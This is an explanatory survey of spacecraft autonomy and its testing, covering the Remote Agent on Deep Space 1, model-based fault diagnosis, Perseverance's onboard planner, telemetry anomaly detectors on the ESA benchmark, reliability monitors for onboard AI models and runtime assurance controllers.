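*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program as having three parts. One of them, the planner, started from goals instead of a list of commands. For the flight, people gave it the goals of working on navigation for an hour a day and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. To navigate, the probe had to photograph asteroids, so the planner scheduled the pictures and the turns needed to point the camera. The planner also had to keep power use within limits and avoid scheduling pictures while the engine was running. The probe's computer took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan.

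The executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, sent them, and checked that they had worked. If the camera shut off during a task that needed it, the executive tried to turn it back on.

The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft to infer the state of each component from the commands and sensor readings. When something failed, it searched the same model for the least drastic repair, such as resetting a device. If every repair failed, the executive abandoned the plan and put the probe in a standby state while the onboard planner, rather than people on Earth, made a new plan that allowed for the failure.

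People still limited the Remote Agent to controlling the ion engine, the camera, the probe's attitude and some power switches. Before the flight, engineers reviewed the commands it issued in rehearsals. During the flight, a single command from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault protection could turn it off.

### Diagnosing a stuck valve

Livingstone used model-based diagnosis, which finds the component states consistent with the commands and sensor readings. Suppose a valve controls the propellant supply to a thruster, and a sensor reports whether propellant is flowing. The computer commands the valve to open, but the sensor reports no flow.

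In this simple model, the valve is either open or stuck closed, and the sensor either works or is stuck at "no flow". Suppose the valve sticks closed once in 1,000 commands and the sensor has a 1-in-500 chance of being stuck.

| Valve | Sensor | Predicted reading | Consistent with "no flow"? | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Working | Flow | No | 0% |
| Stuck closed | Working | No flow | Yes | 33.3% |
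| Open | Stuck | No flow | Yes | 66.6% |
| Stuck closed | Stuck | No flow | Yes | 0.07% |

The reading eliminates only the first row, and a faulty sensor is now the most likely explanation. But the computer can get more evidence by firing the thruster. If the spacecraft doesn't turn, the valve can't be open. That eliminates the third row, and the probability that the valve alone has failed rises to 99.8%. Researchers have also tested this kind of deliberate manoeuvre in laboratories.

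A real spacecraft has too many combinations of component states to list. The Remote Agent's model included 12 power switches with seven possible states each, so the switches alone had nearly 14 billion combinations. Livingstone shortened the search by starting from the conflict. In the example, "valve open" and "sensor working" can't both be true, so it would consider only combinations in which at least one of them is false, beginning with the most likely.

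Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) argued in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that engineers can't prepare a response to every combination of faults on a long mission, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Livingstone could work out a response when the fault occurred. Its model used coarse values such as low, normal and high, which made the model quick to search and easy to build. But Livingstone couldn't calculate how well the spacecraft would fly with a failed thruster.

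The software can sometimes respond to a fault without narrowing it to a single diagnosis. In one Remote Agent scenario, the probe's attitude error meant that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed. Livingstone couldn't determine which, but switching to a different control mode would deal with either failure.

The method is weaker when the real failure is missing from the model. Suppose the valve opens normally, but propellant has frozen in the pipe beyond it. The sensor reports no flow and the spacecraft doesn't turn. The model doesn't include frozen pipes, so the software would again conclude that the valve is stuck, with 99.8% probability. If it opened a backup valve into the same pipe, the repair would fail.

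Livingstone's developers partly allowed for this by giving most components an "unknown" failure state, which is consistent with any reading. If the valve sticks halfway and the sensor reports low flow, the reading matches neither an open nor a closed valve, so the software can report that the valve or the sensor has failed in some unknown way. It can't recommend a specific repair, because it can't predict how the failed component will behave.

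The unknown state would probably not help diagnose the frozen pipe, because a stuck valve already explains every reading. A failure missing from the model is therefore likely to be mistaken for a listed failure that produces similar readings, or to remain unexplained if there is none.

### Two runs on Deep Space 1

The developers had planned a 12-hour run to build confidence, followed by a six-day run. In March 1999, mission managers told them to leave the camera on and limit the engine to 12 hours of thrust, so they replaced the six-day run with a two-day one. On 6 May, an anomaly put the probe in safe mode. Recovery took about a week, so the team skipped the 12-hour run to save time.

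The two-day run started on Monday, 17 May. The planner's search soon diverged from its path in the previous day's ground rehearsal. The team later found that the probe's list of target asteroids differed from the copy on Earth, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Bernard and colleagues admit that the difference made them uneasy, even though they had built the planner to handle new problems.

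The experimenters then fed the Remote Agent false readings indicating that the camera's power switch was stuck on. After repeatedly trying to turn the camera off, it made a new plan that left the camera on. It then turned the probe, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as planned. Two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team used direct commands to collect more information and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

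By late that afternoon the team had found the bug, which had never appeared in thousands of ground runs, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. The team wrote a correction and spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. Managers approved the new run but rejected the correction because the team had not tested it enough. They thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

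The second run, on Friday, went well until the ion engine was due to start. A message carrying an important reading from the probe's flight software never reached the Remote Agent. Without confirmation that the engine had changed state, the Remote Agent stopped sending the start-up commands, and its estimate of the engine's state became wrong.

The mismatch turned out to be harmless, and the Remote Agent completed the rest of the run. Together, the two runs met 100% of the objectives. Bernard and colleagues had not found out why the message was lost, but they had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to such a loss. Repeating the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

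### Chosen faults and unplanned ones

Each objective was a capability to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, so a single success was enough to meet it. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show how often the Remote Agent would succeed.

The experimenters chose the faults and supplied false readings to match them. These tests showed that the software could reason correctly from its model and that its three parts could work together on a real spacecraft, but they couldn't show whether the model contained the faults the spacecraft would actually have.

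The unplanned problems are more informative than the simulated faults. The planner handled the unexpected list of asteroids without help. Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock because its model covered the probe's switches, valves, sensors and other equipment but not the executive. People noticed the deadlock because the engine was still running. After the lost message, the Remote Agent had a wrong estimate and no fresh reading to correct it. Three events are too few to give a success rate, but the two that caused trouble both arose in software, while the experimenters had simulated only equipment faults.

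### Turns that lasted more than 20 minutes

Ground testing had already exposed some wrong assumptions. The planner's testers had assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The two-day schedule also had fewer gaps between activities than the six-day one, so the planner more often had to undo earlier choices and try again, and it sometimes ran out of time.

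The test cases covered every pair of parameter values, but they missed a problem that depended on three values together: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation session and the length of the first turn.

The team would have needed 172,800 tests to check that the Remote Agent could replan at any second of the two-day run. Instead, they identified 25 times when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them, which revealed two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days.

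The team often left known bugs in place and planned the flight to avoid triggering them, because every change to the software required new tests and the team could run only ten in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. From January 1999, a review board considered 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten.

They could do this because they chose what the probe would do. A spacecraft facing an unforeseen event might not be able to avoid the conditions that trigger a bug. Bernard and colleagues also had no method for predicting how the Remote Agent would behave in new situations, which made its design envelope difficult to define.

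### A formal check that found the same kind of bug

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found an equivalent bug in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a model of the software.

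The bug involved a task that counted events. If the count had not changed since its last check, the task went to sleep until the next event. But if an event arrived after the check and before the task fell asleep, the task would miss it and sleep anyway. In the flight version, a second task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send, so neither could continue. Engineers can prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

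Ordinary tests can easily miss such a bug because it depends on precise timing. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different ways, and each test run follows only one. If 3,000 clean runs had been a random sample of flight conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence that deadlocks occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs. But the timing depends on what else the computer is doing, and the ground tests had not reproduced the conditions that caused the deadlock in flight.

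In 1997, the group reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive to a 500-line model, which took about 12 weeks of work. The model checker then ran each check in about 20 seconds or less. The group found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. But the group was evaluating the method, not checking the whole Remote Agent, and after this work ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight.

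After the deadlock, the Ames group spent a weekend looking for its cause without being told where it was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code by eye, and by Sunday the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. This is weaker evidence than the 1997 result, because the group already knew that communication between two processes had failed and recognised the pattern from their earlier work.

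A model checker also tests only the properties people specify, on the model they give it. It can find a deadlock, but it can't detect a wrong duration in the model, such as 20 minutes for a turn that really takes more than an hour.

### Livingstone on Earth Observing-1

NASA next flew a version of Livingstone on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in 2000. JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which first ran on the satellite on 20 September 2003, combined a planner and an executive with software for detecting scientific events. Hayden, Sweet and Christa explain in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One* how they added Livingstone 2 in 2004 to diagnose faults in two imaging instruments and the data recorder.

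The planner could schedule and command observations onboard, but Livingstone 2 only reported its diagnoses and couldn't act on them. The satellite's existing limit checks still protected it, and operators could halt the experiment, as they did for one manoeuvre.

Livingstone 2 could keep several possible explanations and revise them as new readings arrived. In one test, an instrument's cover appeared to stay closed after a command to open. Livingstone 2 reported that either the cover was stuck or both of its position sensors had failed, and ranked the stuck cover, a single fault, as more likely. In another test, the power supply to the cover had failed. Livingstone 2 identified that failure and didn't report a fault in the cover, because the cover wouldn't move without power.

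The diagnosis system passed 16 of 17 scenarios, two of which had no fault. In the ground tests, Hayden and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it listed the injected fault and any other explanations it listed were also possible, so a correct diagnosis could still leave the cause uncertain.

Livingstone 2 missed a fault in the instrument's data gate because the satellite commanded the gate on, then off again before the first reading arrived. The final reading was "off", as it should have been, so there was no sign that the gate had never turned on.

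The software then ran for at least 143 days, with about 15 image collections a day, according to Hayden, Sweet and Shulman in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. None of the components it modelled failed in that time, so every fault Livingstone 2 diagnosed correctly in flight was one the experimenters had injected.

Livingstone 2 raised false alarms twice. In the first case, the data recorder was carrying out two activities at once, and the software detected the effects of one but not the commands that had caused them. In the second, an overloaded processor delayed the report of a command by about 0.3 seconds, so the command appeared to come after its effect. If the software had been allowed to make repairs, it might have tried to repair equipment that was working normally.

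Another unplanned fault stopped the whole Autonomous Sciencecraft when a file disappeared from temporary storage while the planner was running. Recovery required restarting the processor. As on Deep Space 1, the unplanned problems the experimenters reported involved software, timing and data rather than broken equipment.

Livingstone 2 also couldn't estimate how serious a fault was or how soon it would become critical, so operators couldn't use it to judge whether they had time to investigate. Because it handled only discrete states such as open and closed, its developers left out the power system and attitude control, whose values vary continuously. Limit checks cover such values more easily, but they usually test one reading at a time and can't identify the underlying cause.

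### Perseverance changes its own timetable

Onboard planning has since moved from short experiments to daily use. NASA's Perseverance rover has scheduled its own activities on Mars since 5 October 2023, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) report in *In OBP We Trust*.

Earlier Mars rovers followed fixed timetables. Operators couldn't predict exactly how long an activity would take or how warm the rover would be, so they added large margins. On NASA's Curiosity rover, activities used 28% less than planned on average, and much of the spare time and energy went to waste.

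Perseverance's operators still choose the activities, their priorities, when each may run, which depend on others, and how far the battery may drain. Within these limits, the rover decides when to wake, sleep, heat its equipment and start each activity. The rover can start the next activity or go to sleep if a drive finishes early, and it can reschedule the remaining activities if one fails.

Its planner is simpler than the Remote Agent's. It takes activities in order of priority, puts each in a slot that meets the constraints, and doesn't move it again during that scheduling run. It may miss a better timetable, but it can't get stuck undoing and remaking earlier choices. Chien (2025) says in *Trusted AI on Mars* that JPL could prove each run would finish.

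JPL's engineers tested 154 requirements, often using plans that Perseverance had already carried out, and ran three short trials on Mars. They introduced the planner in stages. In the first release, the rover could change the timing of activities but not their order. In the second, it could add optional activities if it had enough time and energy.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run for 656 Martian days and revised its schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Over more than 300 days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its planned work. Few anomalies occurred, and none forced operators to return to fixed timetables. If the risk is constant, this record implies a chance of such a return below about 0.5% a day, at 95% confidence.

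These figures come from the laboratory that built the planner, but they cover far more operating time than the earlier experiments. They are good evidence that a rover can safely adapt to unpredictable temperatures, battery levels and task lengths. But operators knew in advance that all of these would vary and had given the planner ways to respond, so its record is little evidence of how it would handle a contingency nobody had provided for.

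### Routes planned with a generative model

JPL used vision-language models, which work with both images and text, to choose the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human planners normally do this, according to *Perseverance rover completes first AI planned drive on Mars* (2026). Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* explains that the models used the same kinds of images and terrain data as the human planners, and that the rover took up a new set of commands at each waypoint.

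JPL did this planning before sending the commands to Mars, so the generative models didn't control the rover directly. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports that engineers first tested the commands on a detailed simulation of Perseverance. During the drives, the rover's own navigation software evaluated alternative routes around the waypoints. The annotated map in Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* shows the planned and actual routes for 10 December as separate lines.

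Perseverance covered 456 metres in the two drives. They show that a generative model can produce a usable route when engineers check it first. They are very weak evidence of reliability, because two successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78%. A generative model might recognise hazards that nobody had listed in advance, but two drives over terrain already in JPL's data can't show whether it would.

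Perseverance was still using its onboard planner in 2026. By then the rover had driven more than 20 km with it, according to the abstract of a talk given that year, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*. Chien describes a series of satellite tests called FAME, which began flying in autumn 2024 and was due to last three years, with up to 50 spacecraft and other systems taking part. In some tests, a satellite uses its own observations to decide where to look next, and in others it prompts another satellite to look.

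Because this software chooses what to observe, a mistake will usually lose an image rather than the spacecraft. Engineers can therefore risk running it for long periods and learn from unplanned faults, which they had little chance to do in the short runs on Deep Space 1.

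## Tests of software that detects unfamiliar conditions

Perseverance's planner adapts to changes that its operators expected. When nobody has foreseen a change, software must first detect it. Engineers use four kinds of monitor for this: fixed limits on each reading, comparisons of predicted and measured values, learned models of normal telemetry, and checks on whether an input resembles an AI model's training data.

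### Fixed limits

A fixed limit needs almost no computing power, and an engineer can see at once why it raised an alarm. But it misses any fault that leaves every reading within its usual range, such as a radiator that is as warm in shadow as it should be in sunlight.

The best public evidence on how often faults stay within the range of normal readings comes from *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). It includes years of telemetry from two anonymous satellites, Mission 1 and Mission 2, in which engineers and machine-learning specialists marked the unusual events. In Mission 1, 83 of the 196 events (42%) kept every channel within the range of its normal readings. In Mission 2, the same was true of 59 of 644 (9%). The team looked for missions with faults that limit checks had trouble detecting, so these shares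 may be higher than on a typical satellite.

Tighter limits detect more events but raise more false alarms. One of the simplest methods in the benchmark flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the average. Across all Mission 1 channels, it detected 76% of events, but its precision (roughly, the share of alarms that were real) was only 0.2%. On Mission 2, it detected 97% with a precision of 20%, and no other method that Kotowski and colleagues tried on all the channels scored better overall.

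### Testing the gap between prediction and measurement

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. Dividing it by its usual size, the standard deviation σ, and squaring the result gives the normalised squared residual:

*d*² = (measured − predicted)² / σ²

If the errors follow a normal distribution, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 10.83 in only 0.1% of checks. Suppose a model predicts 20.0°C, the sensor reads 21.5°C and σ is 0.5°C. Then *d*² is 9, below the threshold of 10.83. A reading of 21.7°C would give 11.56 and raise an alarm, even if 21.7°C is well within the fixed limits.

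With several sensors, the formula becomes

*d*² = **r**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**r**

where **r** is the list of residuals and **S** is their covariance matrix, which records how large the errors usually are and how closely they rise and fall together. The 0.1% threshold rises to 13.82 for two sensors and 22.46 for six.

Testing sensors together can reveal a fault that separate tests miss. Suppose two thermometers on the same tank have errors with a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations too high, *d*² is about 4.2, which is unremarkable. If one reads two standard deviations too high and the other reads too low by the same amount, *d*² is 80. Each thermometer would pass its own test in both cases.

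A residual test can miss a slow drift if the model bases each prediction on the previous reading. If a sensor drifts by 0.01°C an hour and the test runs hourly, the residual stays near 0.01°C while the total error reaches 10°C in six weeks. A large residual also doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong, as with Schiaparelli's altitude.

The chi-square threshold also depends on the errors being normally distributed, and spacecraft data often don't meet that condition. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on the ESA data, which uses the same formula but measures the distance from the average of normal readings instead of from a prediction. They set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of scores from a validation period. On the full set of Mission 1 channels, the method detected 46% of events,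 but only about one alarm in 145 was real. On 11 channels of Mission 2, every alarm was real, but the method detected less than 7% of events.

### Learning what normal telemetry looks like

Engineers can also train a neural network on past telemetry instead of writing a physical model. A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones, and the software raises an alarm when the error is too large. An autoencoder compresses a stretch of telemetry into a few numbers and then reconstructs the telemetry from them. If it was trained on normal data, it usually reconstructs unusual data badly.

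The ESA benchmark scores detectors by event, so a fault that lasts a week counts the same as one that lasts a minute. Recall, *R*, is the share of events detected. Precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that match an event, multiplied by the share of normal time without an alarm. Without this correction, a detector that was always in alarm would have perfect precision. The main score combines the two:

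F₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

This measure gives more weight to precision than to recall. Kotowski and colleagues chose it with spacecraft engineers, because false alarms take time to investigate and discourage operators from using the system.

| Detector | Data | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, forecasting | Mission 1, six channels | 99.9% | 42.4% | 0.786 |
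| Same method | Mission 1, all channels | 5.0% | 87.0% | 0.061 |
| Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, forecasting | Mission 1, six channels | 99.8% | 72.3% | 0.927 |
| Same method, smaller network | Mission 1, six channels | 99.9% | 61.6% | 0.888 |
| Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, autoencoder | Mission 1, all channels | 85.2% | 40.8% | 0.700 |
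| Same study, clustering | Mission 2, all channels | 72.1% | 62.1% | 0.698 |

The teams used different training and test periods, so small differences between their scores mean little. The drop from 0.786 to 0.061 is a fairer comparison because the same team used the same method in both tests. Monitoring more channels creates more chances for false alarms, and Kotowski and colleagues found that false detections often spread to irrelevant channels because the channels are closely linked. A high score on six channels is therefore weak evidence that a detector could monitor a whole spacecraft.

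Goetze and colleagues made a detector small enough to run on board by cutting the memory it needed from 2,043 to 59 kilobytes, about 0.4% of what a typical CubeSat (a small standardised satellite) has. The score fell by only about four points, but the share of missed events rose from 28% to 38%. They argue that operators can tolerate missed anomalies better than false alarms because the spacecraft's own fault protection provides basic safety. That argument makes sense for a detector that advises people on the ground, but is less convincing for one meant to catch what fault protection misses while nobody is in contact.

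Alcarria and colleagues' results from September 2026 are among the latest on this benchmark. Their software needs no labelled faults and can start in the second month of a mission. Each month it learns from the previous month's data, then fits a curve to the highest 2% of anomaly scores to estimate a threshold that normal data should exceed only 1% of the time. They note that this 1% target does not guarantee the false-alarm rate. In the tests, the software flagged 2.3% of normal readings on Mission 1 and 19.9% on Mission 2. Merging alarms less than six hours apart may account for some of the excess.

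An earlier detector that also needed no labels scored 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2, so the new detector is much better on the first and worse on the second. Alcarria and colleagues also chose a different type of model for each satellite after analysing its complete record, which a new mission wouldn't have. They suggest starting with generic detectors, but these performed poorly in their preliminary tests.

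Monthly retraining helps the software adapt to harmless changes, such as a new season or operating mode, but it could also hide a slow fault. If a bearing gets slightly warmer every month, last month's data already include most of the increase, and the software may never raise an alarm.

### One real alarm in 310

Suppose a monitor checks a spacecraft every minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it gives about 526 false alarms a year. If real events happen 1.7 times a year, like urgent incidents on the space station, and the monitor detects them all, the share of alarms that are real is

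1.7 / (1.7 + 525.6) = 0.0032

or about one in 310. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 309,000 checks. And this is for a single monitor. If each of Mission 1's 58 monitored channels had its own check with the same error rate, there would be more than 30,000 false alarms a year.

Requiring three alarms in a row, as many fault protection monitors do, would cut the single monitor's false alarms to about one every 1,900 years if the errors were independent. But telemetry errors often aren't independent, because a badly calibrated sensor stays badly calibrated from one minute to the next, and a manoeuvre the model wasn't trained on may cause errors for an hour.

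Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another a minute later. The 526 false readings then form about 53 episodes averaging ten minutes, and 81% of the episodes last at least three minutes. The three-in-a-row rule still gives about 43 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in 26 is real. It also misses any real event that lasts less than two minutes. Requiring agreement from a different kind of sensor may work better, as long as the same disturbance doesn't affect both sensors.

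### An explainable monitor for reaction wheels

An anomaly score alone is little help in finding out which alarms are real. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) tried to add an explanation in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*. They trained an autoencoder on normal telemetry from an ESA satellite's four reaction wheels, which spin to control which way the satellite points. When it raises an alarm, a second program groups the autoencoder's internal values into clusters and uses labelled examples to estimate what type of disturbance has occurred and which wheel it affects.

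The researchers tested the system by adding five artificial disturbances to normal data: noise, a constant offset, a spike, a step and a change in the signal's frequency content. They measured performance using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The autoencoder scored 1 in nearly every test and 0.97 in the hardest, an offset on a single wheel.

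The explanations were less reliable. The program usually identified the wheel with a spike or added noise, but for the other disturbances it was strongly biased towards naming the first wheel. An operator who trusted it might switch off a healthy wheel. Capelli and colleagues present the bias as a useful finding because it reveals a weakness in the autoencoder that was not apparent from the detection scores.

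Each artificial disturbance was as strong as the signal itself, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the system can detect faint or slowly growing faults. The system also gave a plausible description of one real anomaly, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would do so. The team set the alarm threshold to keep the false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 526 false alarms a year at one check a minute.

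### Rare faults and new ones

If a rare fault appears in the training data, software can look for the same pattern again, but this doesn't work for a fault that has never happened before.

*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes Allegrini and Pompei's entry in an ESA competition based on Mission 1. Their software takes short pieces of signal from known anomalies and searches new telemetry for similar shapes. It came first, with 0.931, on the part of the test data scored during the contest, and third, with 0.853, on the larger part scored afterwards. These results are good evidence that it can recognise recurring kinds of event, but much weaker evidence that it can detect new faults, which needn't resemble any of the stored shapes.

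Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks on labelled events. The best scored 0.781 on all of Mission 1's channels, compared with 0.065 for their best method that used no labels. The size of this gap is doubtful, because they may have scored the labelled methods reading by reading instead of event by event. They report an accuracy of 97.7% for the best network, but applying their event-based formula to its precision and recall gives about 56%.

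The forecasting method that Kotowski and colleagues tested learned only from normal telemetry, so it didn't need examples of a fault to detect it. On the six channels of Mission 1, it detected 25 of the 29 true anomalies. This result is more encouraging for new faults, but the team chose one of the method's thresholds by hand after examining errors in the training data, and they warn that it may not suit other missions.

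A direct test would remove every example of one kind of fault from the training data, then measure how often the detector finds that kind. An overall score can't measure this, because it mixes kinds of event that were in the training data with kinds that weren't.

### Unusual but harmless, normal but dangerous

Most of the marked events in the ESA data were harmless. In Mission 2, 613 of 644 were "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. If a detector raised an alarm for every marked event and at no other time, only about one alarm in 21 would be for a true anomaly.

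The benchmark's main score treats these harmless events as things to detect, because typical algorithms can't tell them from anomalies. This can penalise a useful detector. The forecasting method's recall on six channels was 42% for all events but 86% for true anomalies, so most of the events it missed were harmless.

A monitor needs the record of commands as well as the telemetry, because better analysis of the telemetry alone won't always distinguish anomalies from normal events. A reset, for example, is an anomaly unless operators commanded it, but the telemetry may look much the same in both cases.

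Conversely, a dangerous change can look normal. If a pressure sensor sticks at a typical value, its readings stay within limits and close to the prediction even as the real pressure rises. Another sensor's readings might reveal the fault, as might the stuck sensor's failure to respond when a valve opens. Without such evidence, none of the four kinds of monitor can detect the fault.

### When an AI model meets unfamiliar images

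Some satellites use AI models to decide which images to send home. These models may perform badly on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning data unlike their training data. One way to detect such inputs is to measure how far the model's internal values for an image are from those for the training images. The distance formula for residuals works here too. But a large distance may only mean that the image shows an unfamiliar landscape, which the model might still classify correctly. A small distance doesn't guarantee a correct classification either, because the internal values may not reflect the detail that has changed.

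*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states. Distribution shift means only that the incoming data have changed. Reliability is in question when the model also behaves inconsistently. Degradation is confirmed only when labels or other outside evidence show that the model is performing worse.

If a satellite waits for confirmation that its model is failing, the model may give important images low scores and the satellite may delete them before anyone on Earth sees them. Engineers then lose the evidence they need to notice and correct the failure, which Geng and colleagues call a "self-blinding loop". Their system, Orbit-AWARE, always keeps some images chosen without the model's scores, and keeps more as soon as the model's reliability is in question.

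One test used 577 images from a California wildfire and a model trained on other disasters. An image counted as critical if it showed at least one destroyed or badly damaged building, and 130 did. The satellite could send only 58 images.

| Method | Critical images sent |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which images matter | 54 |
| Orbit-AWARE | 40 |
| Fixed rule that responds to drift after a delay | 35 |
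| Original model, no monitoring | 32 |
| Original model, with a fixed share chosen independently of its scores | 28 |

Orbit-AWARE responded in the third of 18 time windows, while the fixed rule responded in the seventeenth. As the last row shows, always reserving space for a sample of images chosen independently of the scores did worse than no monitoring at all.

Geng and colleagues used real images but arranged them, using the correct labels, so that the model's ranking got steadily worse. This gradual decline left time for an early warning to be useful. A five-image advantage in one arranged sequence is modest evidence, and a sudden change might give a different result.

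The test also shows how hard it is to judge a replacement model from the images that reach Earth. On those images, the first retrained model seemed clearly worse than the original, so the system rejected it. On separate audit data, however, it was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.651 against the original's 0.631. The second retrained model also seemed worse on the images that reached Earth, but only slightly and within the allowed tolerance, so the system accepted it. On the audit data, it too was better than the original, with an AUC of 0.696.

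### Asking a model the same question six ways

A vision-language model's description of an image may be fluent but wrong. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, tested the Attribute Reliability Monitor (ARM), which needs neither the correct answers nor access to the model's internal workings. ARM prompts a model six times about each thermal satellite image, with different wording each time. In each response, the model estimates how much of the image shows water, cloud, land, snow or ice, and two kinds of cloud shadow. ARM then measures how much the six estimates differ for each attribute.

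A single disagreement may mean little, so ARM adds up the evidence over time with a method called CUSUM:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *z* − 0.25)

Here *z* is the disagreement on the latest image, measured in standard deviations above its average on clean images. ARM stops using an attribute when *C* passes 14.54. In simulations with clean images, this threshold gave a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over 675 images. If the disagreement stays one standard deviation above average, *C* grows by 0.75 per image and passes the threshold after 20 images. A sustained increase of less than 0.25 standard deviations would usually go undetected.

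Mousist then degraded 135 test images in five steps, either by adding stripes or by blurring them.

| Attribute and damage | Average error, clean | Average error, worst damage | ARM's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow or ice, stripes | 2.7 points | 20.3 points | Disabled |
| Land, stripes | 18.3 points | 25.1 points | Disabled |
| Cloud, stripes | 12.8 points | 15.0 points | No alarm |
| Water, blur | 6.0 points | 9.7 points | Disabled |
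| Snow or ice, blur | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | Disabled |

ARM detected the largest failure, which stripes caused in the snow and ice estimates. It missed a smaller decline in the accuracy of the cloud estimates, and it disabled the snow and ice estimates under blur although their error had fallen slightly. Disagreement among the model's answers is therefore a useful warning but an unreliable measure of error. If the model gives the same wrong answer to all six questions, ARM cannot detect the error.

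ARM also checks only for change from a starting point, so it can't detect that a model was poor to begin with. The land estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points even on clean images, and ARM left them in use until the stripes made the answers less consistent. The 135 images overlapped and came from only 15 scenes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 135 unrelated images would.

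### Anomalies that nobody labelled

Kotowski and colleagues built the ESA benchmark starting from engineers' anomaly reports. Specialists then searched the signals for events the reports had left out, partly using detection software. This made the labels more complete, but they still cover only anomalies that somebody recognised. If a detector finds a real fault that nobody labelled, the detection counts as a false alarm.

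Using detection software to find missing labels may also favour similar software in later tests, because the faults it tends to miss are less likely to be labelled. Artificial faults don't avoid this problem. Capelli and colleagues chose their five disturbances, and Mousist chose stripes and blur, so their tests contain only changes they had thought of.

True anomalies are also scarce. Kotowski and colleagues tested algorithms on a part of Mission 2 that contains only nine, and none of the algorithms could accurately distinguish them from the many harmless events. Even a detector that found all nine could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 28% of similar anomalies.

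Engineers could get better evidence by running a detector on a working satellite for years and investigating the unexplained alarms. Some would reveal faults that no benchmark contains. But engineers still couldn't count the faults the detector missed, except for those that later did visible damage.

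## Tests of controllers that adapt after a fault

After a monitor detects that something has changed, the spacecraft has to respond. The smallest adjustment is to switch to a backup that engineers prepared before launch. A controller can also correct a single number in its model, such as the strength of a thruster. If a thruster has failed completely, the controller has to plan again with the ones that still work. The largest adjustment is to compose a response that nobody prepared, which some developers hope language models will be able to do. A controller that can change more can deal with more kinds of event, but engineers can test less of its behaviour beforehand.

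### Switching to a prepared backup

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller they don't fully trust, such as a neural network, by pairing it with a simpler one that they do. The cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the spacecraft to predict the position and speed that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the spacecraft safe from there, the command goes through unchanged.
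4. If not, the backup takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) calls this rule a Simplex filter. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) uses another kind of filter, which changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires instead of replacing it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes safe mode as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance.

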